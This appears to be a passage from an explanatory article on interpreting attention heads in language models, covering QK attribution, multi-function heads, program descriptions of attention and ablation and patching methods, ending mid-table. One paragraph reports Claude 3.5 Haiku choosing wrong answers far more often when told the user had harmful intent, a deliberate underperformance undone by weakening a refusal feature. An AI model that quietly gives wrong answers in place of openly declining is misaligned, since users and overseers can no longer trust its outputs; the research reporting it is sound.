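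Position may matter a good deal to where a head attends. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied attention to recent tokens in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split the model's weight matrices into simple pieces and wrote each attention score as a sum over pairs of these pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. One pair was active on nearly every token and contributed most at short distances, whatever the words were. When they removed the query piece of this pair, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended to them strongly. These included a textbook previous-token head in the second layer, which had put about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

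In that model, "the previous-token head" refers to the wrong part, because a single piece of the weights produces the behaviour across many heads. Some of the attention from "Sally" to "Aunt" in Haiku might likewise arise because the two words are next to each other. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use a related method on GPT-2 small in *Weights Read and Write Features*. For the prompt about Mary and John, they find pieces of weight matrices that carry out induction and others that detect a repeated name.

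Even in Haiku, a single rule rarely explains fully why a head attends to a token. Kamath and colleagues changed the prompt so that it mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". One pair of features matched "Mary" on the query side with "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, as in textbook induction. Another pair, which textbook induction doesn't cover, matched "name of aunt/uncle" features on both sides. The two pairs contributed independently, with no strong interaction between "Mary" and "name of aunt/uncle". The researchers also saw other contributions, including a general bias towards names, and call their own picture "a dramatic oversimplification".

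The pairs can also show what activates a head. Haiku answers "grand" ("big") when given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is". Earlier graphs had shown features for smallness leading to features for largeness, but not what made the heads perform the reversal. QK attribution pointed to "opposite" features on the query side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features, the model's answers shifted towards "petit" ("small") and its synonyms. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces a similar English example in a different model, where features related to "large" and "opposite" drive the key side and the OV circuit turns the representation of "large" into that of "small".

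### The correct answer to a multiple-choice question

The frozen graph was even less informative when Haiku had to say whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The model answered "B", and the graph traced this answer to the "B" in the question. It didn't show how the model picked "B" over "A" and "C", which is all the question tests.

Ameisen and colleagues had found features that were active on correct answers and guessed that these drew the model's attention. QK attribution supported the guess. In the heads that carried the edge, "correct answer" features on the key side raised the attention score. A constant term on the query side produced some of this effect in any context, and the effect was stronger when the context required a multiple-choice answer.

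Kamath and colleagues then steered these features on the key side by adding or subtracting them. In one run they weakened the features on the tokens of answer B. In others they also added them to the tokens of answer A or answer C, and the model's choice shifted with the features. This rules out the simpler explanation that the heads attend to the second option by default.

This explanation doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to come from features for the end of the war in the question and for 1945 in the option. But part of the input from other tokens came from error nodes, which represent the part of an activation that the features fail to reproduce, and Kamath and colleagues could not trace the step any further. "It attended to B because 'correct answer' was active there" explains more than "it said B because it attended to B", but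 it leaves open why "correct answer" was active there.

### Is a banana yellow?

In the next case, the researchers expected to find a natural story about attention but didn't. They asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It said "Yes", and "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red".

Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out that a banana is yellow and then compares this with the colour in the question. This was their starting hypothesis, and a person might explain the answers the same way. In the yellow case, tracing back from the answer led them to a feature for plausible properties of things. In the red case, it led to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the word "banana", and the banana features that fed them did not differ in any way that would account for the different results.

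Different heads carried the information in the two cases. Concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and discordance heads did so when they clashed. Banana and yellow features together raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while banana and red features did the reverse. The OV circuits of the concordance heads then wrote "plausible property", and those of the discordance heads wrote "discordant statement". On this account, the QK circuit itself checks whether the colour fits, and a map averaged over all the heads could show the same link from colour to "banana" in both cases.

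For the intervention, they used the yellow prompt but added a "red" feature to these heads' query-side input and subtracted a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one such head also flipped the answer.

The flip alone fits both stories, because a model that first computed "yellow" and then compared it with the stated colour would also say "No" if someone changed that colour to red. The shift in attention is stronger evidence, because it occurred in the heads that the attributions had picked out and in the predicted direction. But looking up a colour is hard to separate from checking for a match. The vector at "banana" might already contain information about yellowness, and the QK circuit could be responding to that. And if no features for a computed answer are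 found, the autoencoder may have missed them.

Arithmetic gave similar results. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when the 5 was replaced with 6. The same heads attended from "23" to the second number. The relevant query-side feature represented numbers spaced five apart, and it matched "5" but clashed with "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model computed the sum before comparing it with 23.

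Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single clash is enough to reject it. They don't yet know the range of properties the heads can check.

### What the pairs leave out

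QK attribution explains the score of one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. If the invented text above contained a second aunt, Jane, with the same features as Sally, each would get a weight of 0.48. Sally's weight would fall by almost half, but the table of pairs for "Sally" would not change. One can compare the tables for all positions, and they include pairs that lower a score, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

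The number of pairs is also a problem. With a hundred active features on each side, a single score has 10,000 pairs. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes an experimental alternative that learns matched features for the two sides, so that each query feature interacts only with its matching key feature. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that a head's attention may depend on the balance between positive and negative pairs, which a short rule can't easily express. It also notes that the features that determine where a head attends may differ from those it passes on. In the Sally case, "name of aunt/uncle" attracted the attention, but the heads passed on "Sally".

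Kamath and colleagues also had to steer many heads in the Sally experiment, roughly 3 to 10% of those in the model. They suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending, and they needed to steer fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. They may have needed many heads partly because one attention behaviour is often spread over several. When Jermyn and colleagues forced each attention feature in a replacement layer to use only one head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. These results support a story about a group of heads better than one about a single "head that finds Sally".

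Finally, people labeled the features by looking at examples of text where each one was active. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabeled features even in simple addition. They had labeled one as a feature for sums that end in 5, but it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. A "correct answer" feature may similarly respond to something narrower than correctness. Steering shows that the feature affects the choice, but its label could still be wrong.

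### Starting from a known feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid autoencoders by deciding in advance which feature to look for. Suppose a head attends to the fruits in a mixed list after a request for fruits, and we want to know whether it uses each item's category. For each query and matching item, they multiply every entry of the query vector by every entry of the item's key vector, then average the resulting tables. They do the same for items that don't match and subtract the second average from the first, which cancels what the two have in common. The directions that remain show where the query and key vectors encode the category.

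They first tried this on single attention heads trained on an artificial task with two known hidden variables. The method recovered the right number of directions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the variables apart. Swapping both variables between two positions moved all the attention from one position to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, the variables overlapped and the method no longer separated them properly.

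In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each of five categories needed only one direction. Swapping these parts of the key vectors moved far more attention between categories, such as from a fruit to an animal, than swapping random directions did, though not all of it. Lee and colleagues also gave the model lists that assigned nine objects to lettered boxes, and asked which box held the jam. Some heads found the box using both the jam's position in the list and the word "jam" itself. Swapping either one moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

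Such a result can show that a particular feature influences where a head attends, and how much of the score it accounts for. In Lee and colleagues' example, part of the score was unexplained. The method can't find a feature that nobody thought to test, so it would not have led someone who expected the model to compute "yellow" first to discover concordance heads. The experiments measured shifts in attention, so they don't show how much the model's answers depended on those shifts.

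### Removing what the head reads

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) present a method for finding which earlier parts of a model caused a head to attend to a given token. The method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest sets of earlier components, and of directions those components write to, without which the head would not have attended there. It needs only one run of the model and no features learned in advance.

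The candidate directions come from singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation that splits W_QK into pairs of one query-side and one key-side direction. The score is a sum over these pairs, and often only a few contribute much. But a head that detects whether two tokens are identical should use most or all of its directions, as *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) points out, so a short list would not describe it well. The method works best if the directions correspond to meaningful features, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that they tend to.

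In place of softmax, ACC uses relative attention, which is the score of one token minus the average score of the others. In the invented example, "Sally" has a relative attention of 4.2 − 0.6, or 3.6. This measure is linear, so ACC can divide it among the components that contributed to it. But ACC can then credit a component that hardly affected the attention weight. If a component lowered the score of "visiting" from 0 to −10, the relative attention of "Sally" would jump to 8.6, while its actual weight would rise only from 0.94 to 0.95.

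*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with ACC++, a successor to ACC. ACC++ treats every combination of an earlier component and a direction as a possible signal, and ranks the signals by their effect on the real attention weight. It then removes them one by one, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. To build a circuit for the prompt, it starts from the components that directly affect the answer and repeats this process for each head it reaches. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, these circuits averaged 154 connections in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 under ACC. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the average fell from 7,086 to 215.

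This procedure identifies the signals that a head's attention weight depended on. To test whether the model's answer also depended on them, Franco and colleagues removed some of these signals from the model, which often changed its performance on the task. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a different choice could give a larger or smaller circuit.

The signals have no labels, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from texts in which it was strong. A judge model then checked the descriptions against other texts. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2. To pass, a description only had to fit the strong examples more often than random ones, so these figures are generous.

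A trace can also stop short of the step we most want explained. Gemma-2 completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to ACC++, an MLP layer wrote a signal at "is" that caused a later head to attend to "Dallas", and this head then moved "Austin" to the end. But ACC++ doesn't trace what makes an MLP layer write its signal, so it doesn't show how the request for a capital led to that signal.

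The method did find a difference that GPT-2 small's attention maps would not show. One of the late heads that copy the correct name attends to that name whether it comes first or second, but for different reasons. When the recipient is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the late head responds to it. In the sentence about Mary and John, the recipient comes first, so that signal can't pick her out. For sentences in this order, the head received markedly different signals, whose descriptions were vaguer and concerned repetition and parallel structure. Franco and colleagues say the descriptions are only suggestive, but the signals differ however they are described.

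## Does a head do the same thing on other inputs?

People who speak of "the head that finds the correct answer" are usually generalising from one prompt, or one kind of prompt. Kamath and colleagues warn that the labels in their diagrams describe each head's role on the prompt they are studying, and that they don't expect it to play only that role elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers call a head an "answer selection head" if selecting answers is at least one of the things it does. People easily forget such caveats once a head has a name. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual practice of picking a task, finding the heads that matter to it and naming them after it.

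Stories read from attention maps depend on naming heads by their function. If a head has several functions, a large weight in its map doesn't show which one it was performing, and a function inferred from a few examples may not be the one it performs on the next input.

### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described how such inferences go wrong. They studied neurons rather than heads. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in the final vector that BERT produces for a sentence. To find out what a neuron responds to, they ran a dataset through the model and read the ten sentences that gave the neuron its highest values.

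Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have formed a clear idea of what the neuron does, but that idea would have depended on the dataset.

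Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, had patterns just as often as lists for single neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of language and occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so a neuron's highest values in different datasets come from unrelated sentences. Second, similar sentences lie close together in that space, so when one ranks near the top of a list, its neighbours tend to as well, and the list looks coherent even if the neuron doesn't encode what they share. Third, some people see patterns more readily than others, and the six annotators ranged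 from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per list.

In 23 to 30% of cases, a given word became steadily more or less frequent within a single dataset as a given neuron's value rose. This pattern held across all four datasets in only 1.9% of cases, which is still far more than chance would produce.

### Line widths, years and split words

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with heads. Anthropic built the tool, also called HeadVis, to show a head's attention over a large, varied sample of text. Researchers can also type in new sentences and see which features drive the attention. Luger and colleagues used it on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

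The simplest was a kind of induction head that works on rhyme. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because features for the sound at the end of each line matched. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head copies a word.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes another head, in a study of how Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The researchers removed the line breaks from prose and put them back at set intervals of between 15 and 150 characters. On this text, the head attends from each line break to the previous one and helps compute the line width.

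On the wider sample, the head also attended from one part of a year or long word to an earlier part. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In long words, it attends from "ability" to "interpret", for example. The original description was correct for wrapped text, but a large weight in this head's map may have nothing to do with line widths.

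Luger and colleagues checked whether these behaviours also differ inside the head, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's query, key and output vectors fell into a separate cluster for each behaviour. Luger and colleagues treat PCA only as a source of hypotheses, because a difference that stands out in PCA may have no effect on the attention score. A more direct test would be to split the head into three parts, one for each behaviour, and check whether the parts together reproduce the original head.

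Even the description of a single behaviour was partly wrong. From the maps, the head appeared to link the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. QK attributions on individual examples were consistent with this, pairing a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they don't explain.

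Only thirteen of the thousand years are exceptions, so a random sample of fifty would have a roughly even chance of missing them all. A list of the head's strongest examples, however long, would not reveal the exceptions, because a year like 1990 would never appear on it.

### A job broader than its name

Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that Kamath and colleagues had studied on multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text. PCA showed one continuous cloud. On many kinds of text, the head's OV circuit copied whatever was at the attended position. Its QK circuit matched features for content marked as relevant with features for being about to produce such content. This happened in multiple-choice questions, a dialogue between two speakers, and a function for classifying sentiment. Luger and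 colleagues think the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention.

The features involved were different in each case, so the head might do one thing or many similar things. To find out, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked at which other features ended up close to it. Those features marked other kinds of relevant content, although in the residual stream they were nearly orthogonal to one another. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, only other year features ended up close to it.

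Their best guess is that the answer selection head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description of it precise enough to test. "It attends to relevant content" fits every example, but almost anything a head attends to could be called relevant. "Relevant content" is close to what Craver calls a filler term.

The narrower description may not hold even for multiple-choice questions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, points out that a model can mark an option as correct only if it has already read the question. The post tested Llama 3 models on questions in the usual order and with the options first. One large model scored 98.6% in the usual order and 91.8% with the options first. In all three set-ups tested, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders. These heads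 can't always be responding to a "correct answer" feature on the option, though they might use one when it is available. The post didn't test Haiku.

A change of context can make Haiku's answer selection heads attend to the wrong answer. Researchers at Anthropic gave Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, and the heads frequently attended to the wrong option. Weakening a single feature related to refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. With the added statement, the heads were still selecting the answer, but a story that they find the correct one would often have been false.

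### The odd one out

The head that Luger and colleagues understood least is in the middle layers. It attends mostly from and to places, along with some people and sports teams. One text counts against the idea that it links things that belong together. There, the head attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

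They therefore wrote sentences with one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who did not play for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that each claimed five cities were in the same country, when one was not. In 98% of these, the head gave the foreign city more weight than any of the country's own cities.

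The head's weights showed the same relation. With the averages subtracted, a country's query vector pointed away from the key vectors of its own cities (a mean cosine of −0.47) and was almost at right angles to those of foreign cities (0.01). In the residual stream, the vectors for countries and their own cities point slightly the same way (0.17), so the head's weights reverse this similarity.

The pattern was much harder to see on natural text. Some of the head's strongest examples weren't about places. Others linked places in the same region, with no odd one out.

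In one example that looked like noise, the head attended to a word only because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. According to QK attribution, the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and its OV circuit writes Zambia features.

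When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. This is good evidence that a match between the two sides suppresses the attention. But something else about Ivory Coast must also have mattered, because the median weight for the 51 other African countries was only 0.27, even though they don't match Zambia either.

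Another difference is that the country itself didn't fit here and attended to something that did, whereas in the constructed sentences it attended to the city that didn't fit. Luger and colleagues see these as two cases of a broader behaviour, and think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. These tests also tracked only where the head attends, not what the model uses it for.

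### How common are heads with several jobs?

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two tasks. For each head, the researchers inspected the ten features it contributed to most, and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. The count depends on a person's judgement of what is related, so they also tested one head that seemed both to copy digits and to continue the strings of random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. They ablated each head in its layer in turn, and removing this one hurt performance the most on both tasks.

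Sometimes a head has two behaviours that favour different outputs on the same input. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Second" after "First", and also promotes acronyms. After "the First Limited Corporation", this head could promote either "Second" or "FLC".

A head's attention map can also be clean on one dataset and messy on another. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) found a head that, at the last token, attended only to the word "Phishing" on every inspected input from a dataset of suspicious web addresses. On other datasets, the head's attention showed no clear pattern.

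Naming heads after human abilities is especially risky. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the outputs of a model's heads to identify which of eight mental functions a question required. They named heads after the functions for which the classifier relied on them most. They then reduced the output of each group of heads with the same name almost to zero and counted how many of the model's answers stayed roughly the same. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

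| Heads silenced | Retrieving facts from the context | Recalling stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 85% | 84% |
| "Retrieval" heads | 8% | 33% |
| "Recall" heads | 75% | 38% |

The retrieval column fits the names very well. In the recall column, however, silencing the "retrieval" heads changed at least as many answers as silencing the "recall" heads. A second measure, which scored how similar the answers were, showed a bigger effect for the "recall" heads. The names fit Qwen3-8B better, because silencing its "retrieval" heads affected recall no more than silencing random heads.

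Abstract descriptions may fit heads in larger models better. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) took heads that seemed to help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words and tested them by changing the words' position and part of speech. The heads in a 410-million-parameter model were considerably more robust to these changes than those in a 14-million-parameter model. The smaller model's heads may have been doing something simpler that happened to help with word meanings.

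### What the best examples leave out

A list of the inputs on which a head or feature is most active leaves out those on which it should be active, according to its description, but isn't. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* found a feature in the output of a GPT-2 small head that seemed to mark the end of web addresses. But if "twitter" appeared in the text, it drew attention away from the address and suppressed the feature. The feature therefore marks web addresses only in texts without "twitter", a condition that a list of its top examples wouldn't reveal.

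Such exceptions affected over a quarter of features even in the first layer. For the features studied, 5 to 25% of the texts with the right pattern also contained a word that suppressed the response. When the researchers added more copies of that word, the feature's activity fell further.

Typical text can also give a misleading picture of what a head does. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked heads by how far their behaviour in context departed from their average behaviour. Induction heads came in the bottom third on natural text, because the repetition they respond to is rare there. On repeated text, four of them showed the largest increases of any head. A broad dataset can therefore almost completely hide a job that can look like a head's only one on a narrow dataset.

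Two descriptions of a head may also fit the same examples. Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that linked words by grammatical relation, such as verbs and their objects. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested each possible role of a BERT head separately. Depending on the task, 42 to 89% of the heads that qualified as grammatical also qualified as attending to neighbouring words. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, so telling which description is better requires sentences where they are far apart.

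### Descriptions written as programs

A description in ordinary words can be interpreted in many ways. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced such descriptions with Python programs that predict a head's whole attention map from the text. They recorded the maps of all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset of simple stories. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, received a summary of each head's largest attention weights and wrote a program to reproduce them. It then revised the program once, using examples of the program's best and worst predictions. The full set of programs cost about $150 to produce.

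Hayes and colleagues scored each program by intersection over union (IoU). If A is the head's map and Â the program's, then

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the program gives everything to the first, the score for that position is 0.67 / 1.33, or 0.50.

They also tried the programs on heads they weren't written for. In their main text, they report that the best program for each head scored 0.69 on average in GPT-2 small, 0.74 in TinyLlama and 0.79 in the Llama model. Their appendix gives lower averages, 0.61 for GPT-2 small and 0.67 for TinyLlama. The program written for the head itself averaged only 0.46 in GPT-2 small and 0.28 in TinyLlama. For 96% of GPT-2 small's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, the best program had been written for another head.

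This suggests that many of the winning programs are generic. In GPT-2 small, a substantial share of them attend mainly to the first token. Such a program can score very well and still fail to capture what a head does. Barbero and colleagues described a Gemma head that attends to the beginning marker unless the previous token is an apostrophe. If apostrophes affected 2 positions out of 100, a program that always attends to the beginning marker would match the other 98 and score 98 / 102, or 0.96, but it would be wrong at the only positions where the head adds much.

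Hayes and colleagues therefore also replaced the heads' attention maps with the programs' maps, starting with the heads that matched best, and left the OV circuits unchanged. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. On six question-answering benchmarks, they could replace 30 to 40% of the heads without a significant loss. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

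That conclusion is too strong, because deleting the same heads often worked as well. Deletion and replacement gave nearly the same benchmark results until about half the heads in GPT-2 small, or a third of those in TinyLlama, had been removed or replaced. The perplexity results are better evidence. In GPT-2 small and the Llama model, the programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested, so they had captured something the models use. In TinyLlama, this advantage appeared only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, probably because the first ones replaced were mostly attention sinks.

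Replacing only 5 to 10% of the heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. This shows that the models are sensitive to where these heads attend. But it is a weak test of the right programs, because a head that normally adds almost nothing will harm the model's predictions if a program forces it to attend to ordinary words.

A good match shows that a short rule predicts where a head attends on texts like those tested. If replacement also works better than deletion, the model can use the rule's map to some extent. Neither result shows that the head follows the rule. A program that linked "1" to any three digits after it would match the year behaviour of the line-width head on most texts but fail on 1990. Simple stories also seldom mention years. The programs also leave out what information the head moves from the position it attends to.

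### Sorting attention maps as images

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, looked for recurring patterns in attention maps without defining the patterns in advance. They treated each map as a greyscale image, hid half of it, and trained a vision model to fill in the missing half. The training set was 72 million maps from three StarCoder2 code-writing models processing Java files. They then used the compact summary that the vision model had learned for each map to sort each head's maps into clusters.

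Comparing a head's attention maps across tasks gives a rough answer to whether it does the same thing on other inputs. In the smallest StarCoder2 model, most heads produced only a few kinds of map across eleven tasks, but in the larger models some heads produced many. When the input was random tokens, most of the recognisable structure disappeared.

The number of clusters can differ from the number of jobs, though. The line-width head links "776" to "1" and "ability" to "interpret", and both links would appear as a bright dot next to the diagonal, so different jobs could fall into one cluster. The answer selection head, in contrast, might produce very different images while doing a single job.

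Katzy and colleagues also used a classifier to predict whether the model's completion was correct, given the cluster that each head's map fell into. Its accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. So the maps contain some information about errors, but not much for most tasks.

Finally, Katzy and colleagues silenced the heads the classifier relied on most. The best result was a net gain of 271 correct answers out of 2,000 (13.6%), on the task of predicting the end of a line. Silencing several hundred heads made every previously correct answer wrong. Silencing small numbers of heads raised accuracy whether the classifier had linked those heads to correct answers or to wrong ones, so the link didn't show whether a head was helping. They say their method identifies patterns but doesn't explain them, and they recommend it for choosing which heads to study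 more closely.

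## How is each step of a story tested?

Wang and colleagues replaced the story about Mary and John with an account of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. They worked backwards from the answer, searching first for heads that act directly on the output, then for heads that act on those, and so on back to the names in the prompt. Removing a head's contribution tests whether the output depends on that head, and changing the connection between two steps tests whether one depends on the other. Testing claims about what a head passes on requires carefully matched sentences, and trying new kinds of sentence shows where the account no longer holds.

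### Comparing the two names

All these experiments need a measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's.

Suppose the logits are 15.0 for "Mary" and 11.5 for "John". The difference is 3.5, so "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". If an intervention lowers "Mary" to 13.2 and raises "John" to 12.0, the difference falls to 1.2 and "Mary" is 3.3 times as probable. The intervention has removed 2.3 of the original difference of 3.5, or 66%.

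GPT-2 small's average logit difference on these sentences was 3.56. A head that raises both names' logits equally doesn't affect this measure, which suits the question of why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John". But the measure also misses heads that lead the model to name a person at all. On average, the model gave the correct name a probability of 49%, so other continuations were often likely too.

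### Removing what a head contributes

The simplest test is zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Michel and colleagues used it in 2019 on BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed little.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, though. Suppose a head outputs a single number that averages 4 on similar sentences and is 5 on this one. Later layers may depend on a value near 4. Zeroing the head then changes its output by 5, and most of the damage comes from removing the 4 that is common to all these sentences. Mean ablation replaces the 5 with the average of 4, so it removes only the difference of 1 that is specific to this sentence.

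Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, so they switched to mean ablation. They averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Sue gave a drink to". The average preserves that there is a name at a given position, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the repetition, because they all repeat a name.

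A third option, resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt chosen at random. The model really produces this value, but the result depends on which prompt is drawn. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, notes that results depend on the replacement value, the output measure and the reference inputs, and that researchers often don't state these choices.

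### Patching in two directions

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt, and it can run in either direction. In noising, the experimenter runs the original prompt but inserts one head's output from an altered prompt, which tests whether the model can do without the head's normal output. In denoising, the experimenter runs the altered prompt but restores one head's original output, to test whether that output is enough to bring the answer back.

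Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer "Mary". Noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. If both heads are necessary, noising either one removes the answer, and denoising only one does not restore it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model, in which patching any one component flips the decision but removing any one does not.

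Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, traced the disagreement to an interaction term, which measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

interaction = Y(original) − Y(denoised) − Y(noised) + Y(altered)

Here Y is the output measure in each of the four runs. If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either head is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are necessary. The noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus this interaction.

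Researchers ranked all of GPT-2 small's attention heads by both noising and denoising. When the altered prompt swapped the two names, the rankings had a correlation of 0.92. When it contained three random names, the correlation was only 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Each ranking also missed heads that matter to the task. Noising gave low scores to backup heads, which take over when an experimenter removes the heads that normally do the job. Denoising gave scores near zero to heads that detect a repeated name, because these heads depend on others being active. Using both methods, with prompts that differ as little as possible, is therefore much safer than relying on one.

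### Changing a single connection

A head can influence the answer along many routes. To test one step of a story, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes what one component receives from another. To test whether an earlier head affects where a later head attends, for example, one can:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with three random names, and save all activations.
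2. Run the original prompt again, but give the earlier head its output from the random-name prompt and freeze every other head at its original output.
3. Let the MLP layers recompute as usual.
4. Save the query that the later head would now compute.
5. Run the original prompt once more with only this query replaced, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them. If the logit difference falls, the answer depends on the connection being tested, although the signal may still pass through MLP layers on the way.

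The researchers began with the heads' direct effects on the output. Three late heads, which they called name movers, raised the correct name's logit the most. These are the heads that put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary". To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers took the vector at each name, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, including the copy suppression head, attended to names in the same way but lowered their logits.

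Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four in the middle layers. When they patched the connections from all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The logit difference also fell, even though the patch changed only the name movers' queries. The answer therefore depends on where the name movers attend, which no attention map could show.

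The four heads are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. They attend from the last position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Path patching to their values then led back to heads that detect the repetition. This is the whole circuit for the prompt about Mary and John:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
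| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", and signal that "John" is repeated |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal the same thing |
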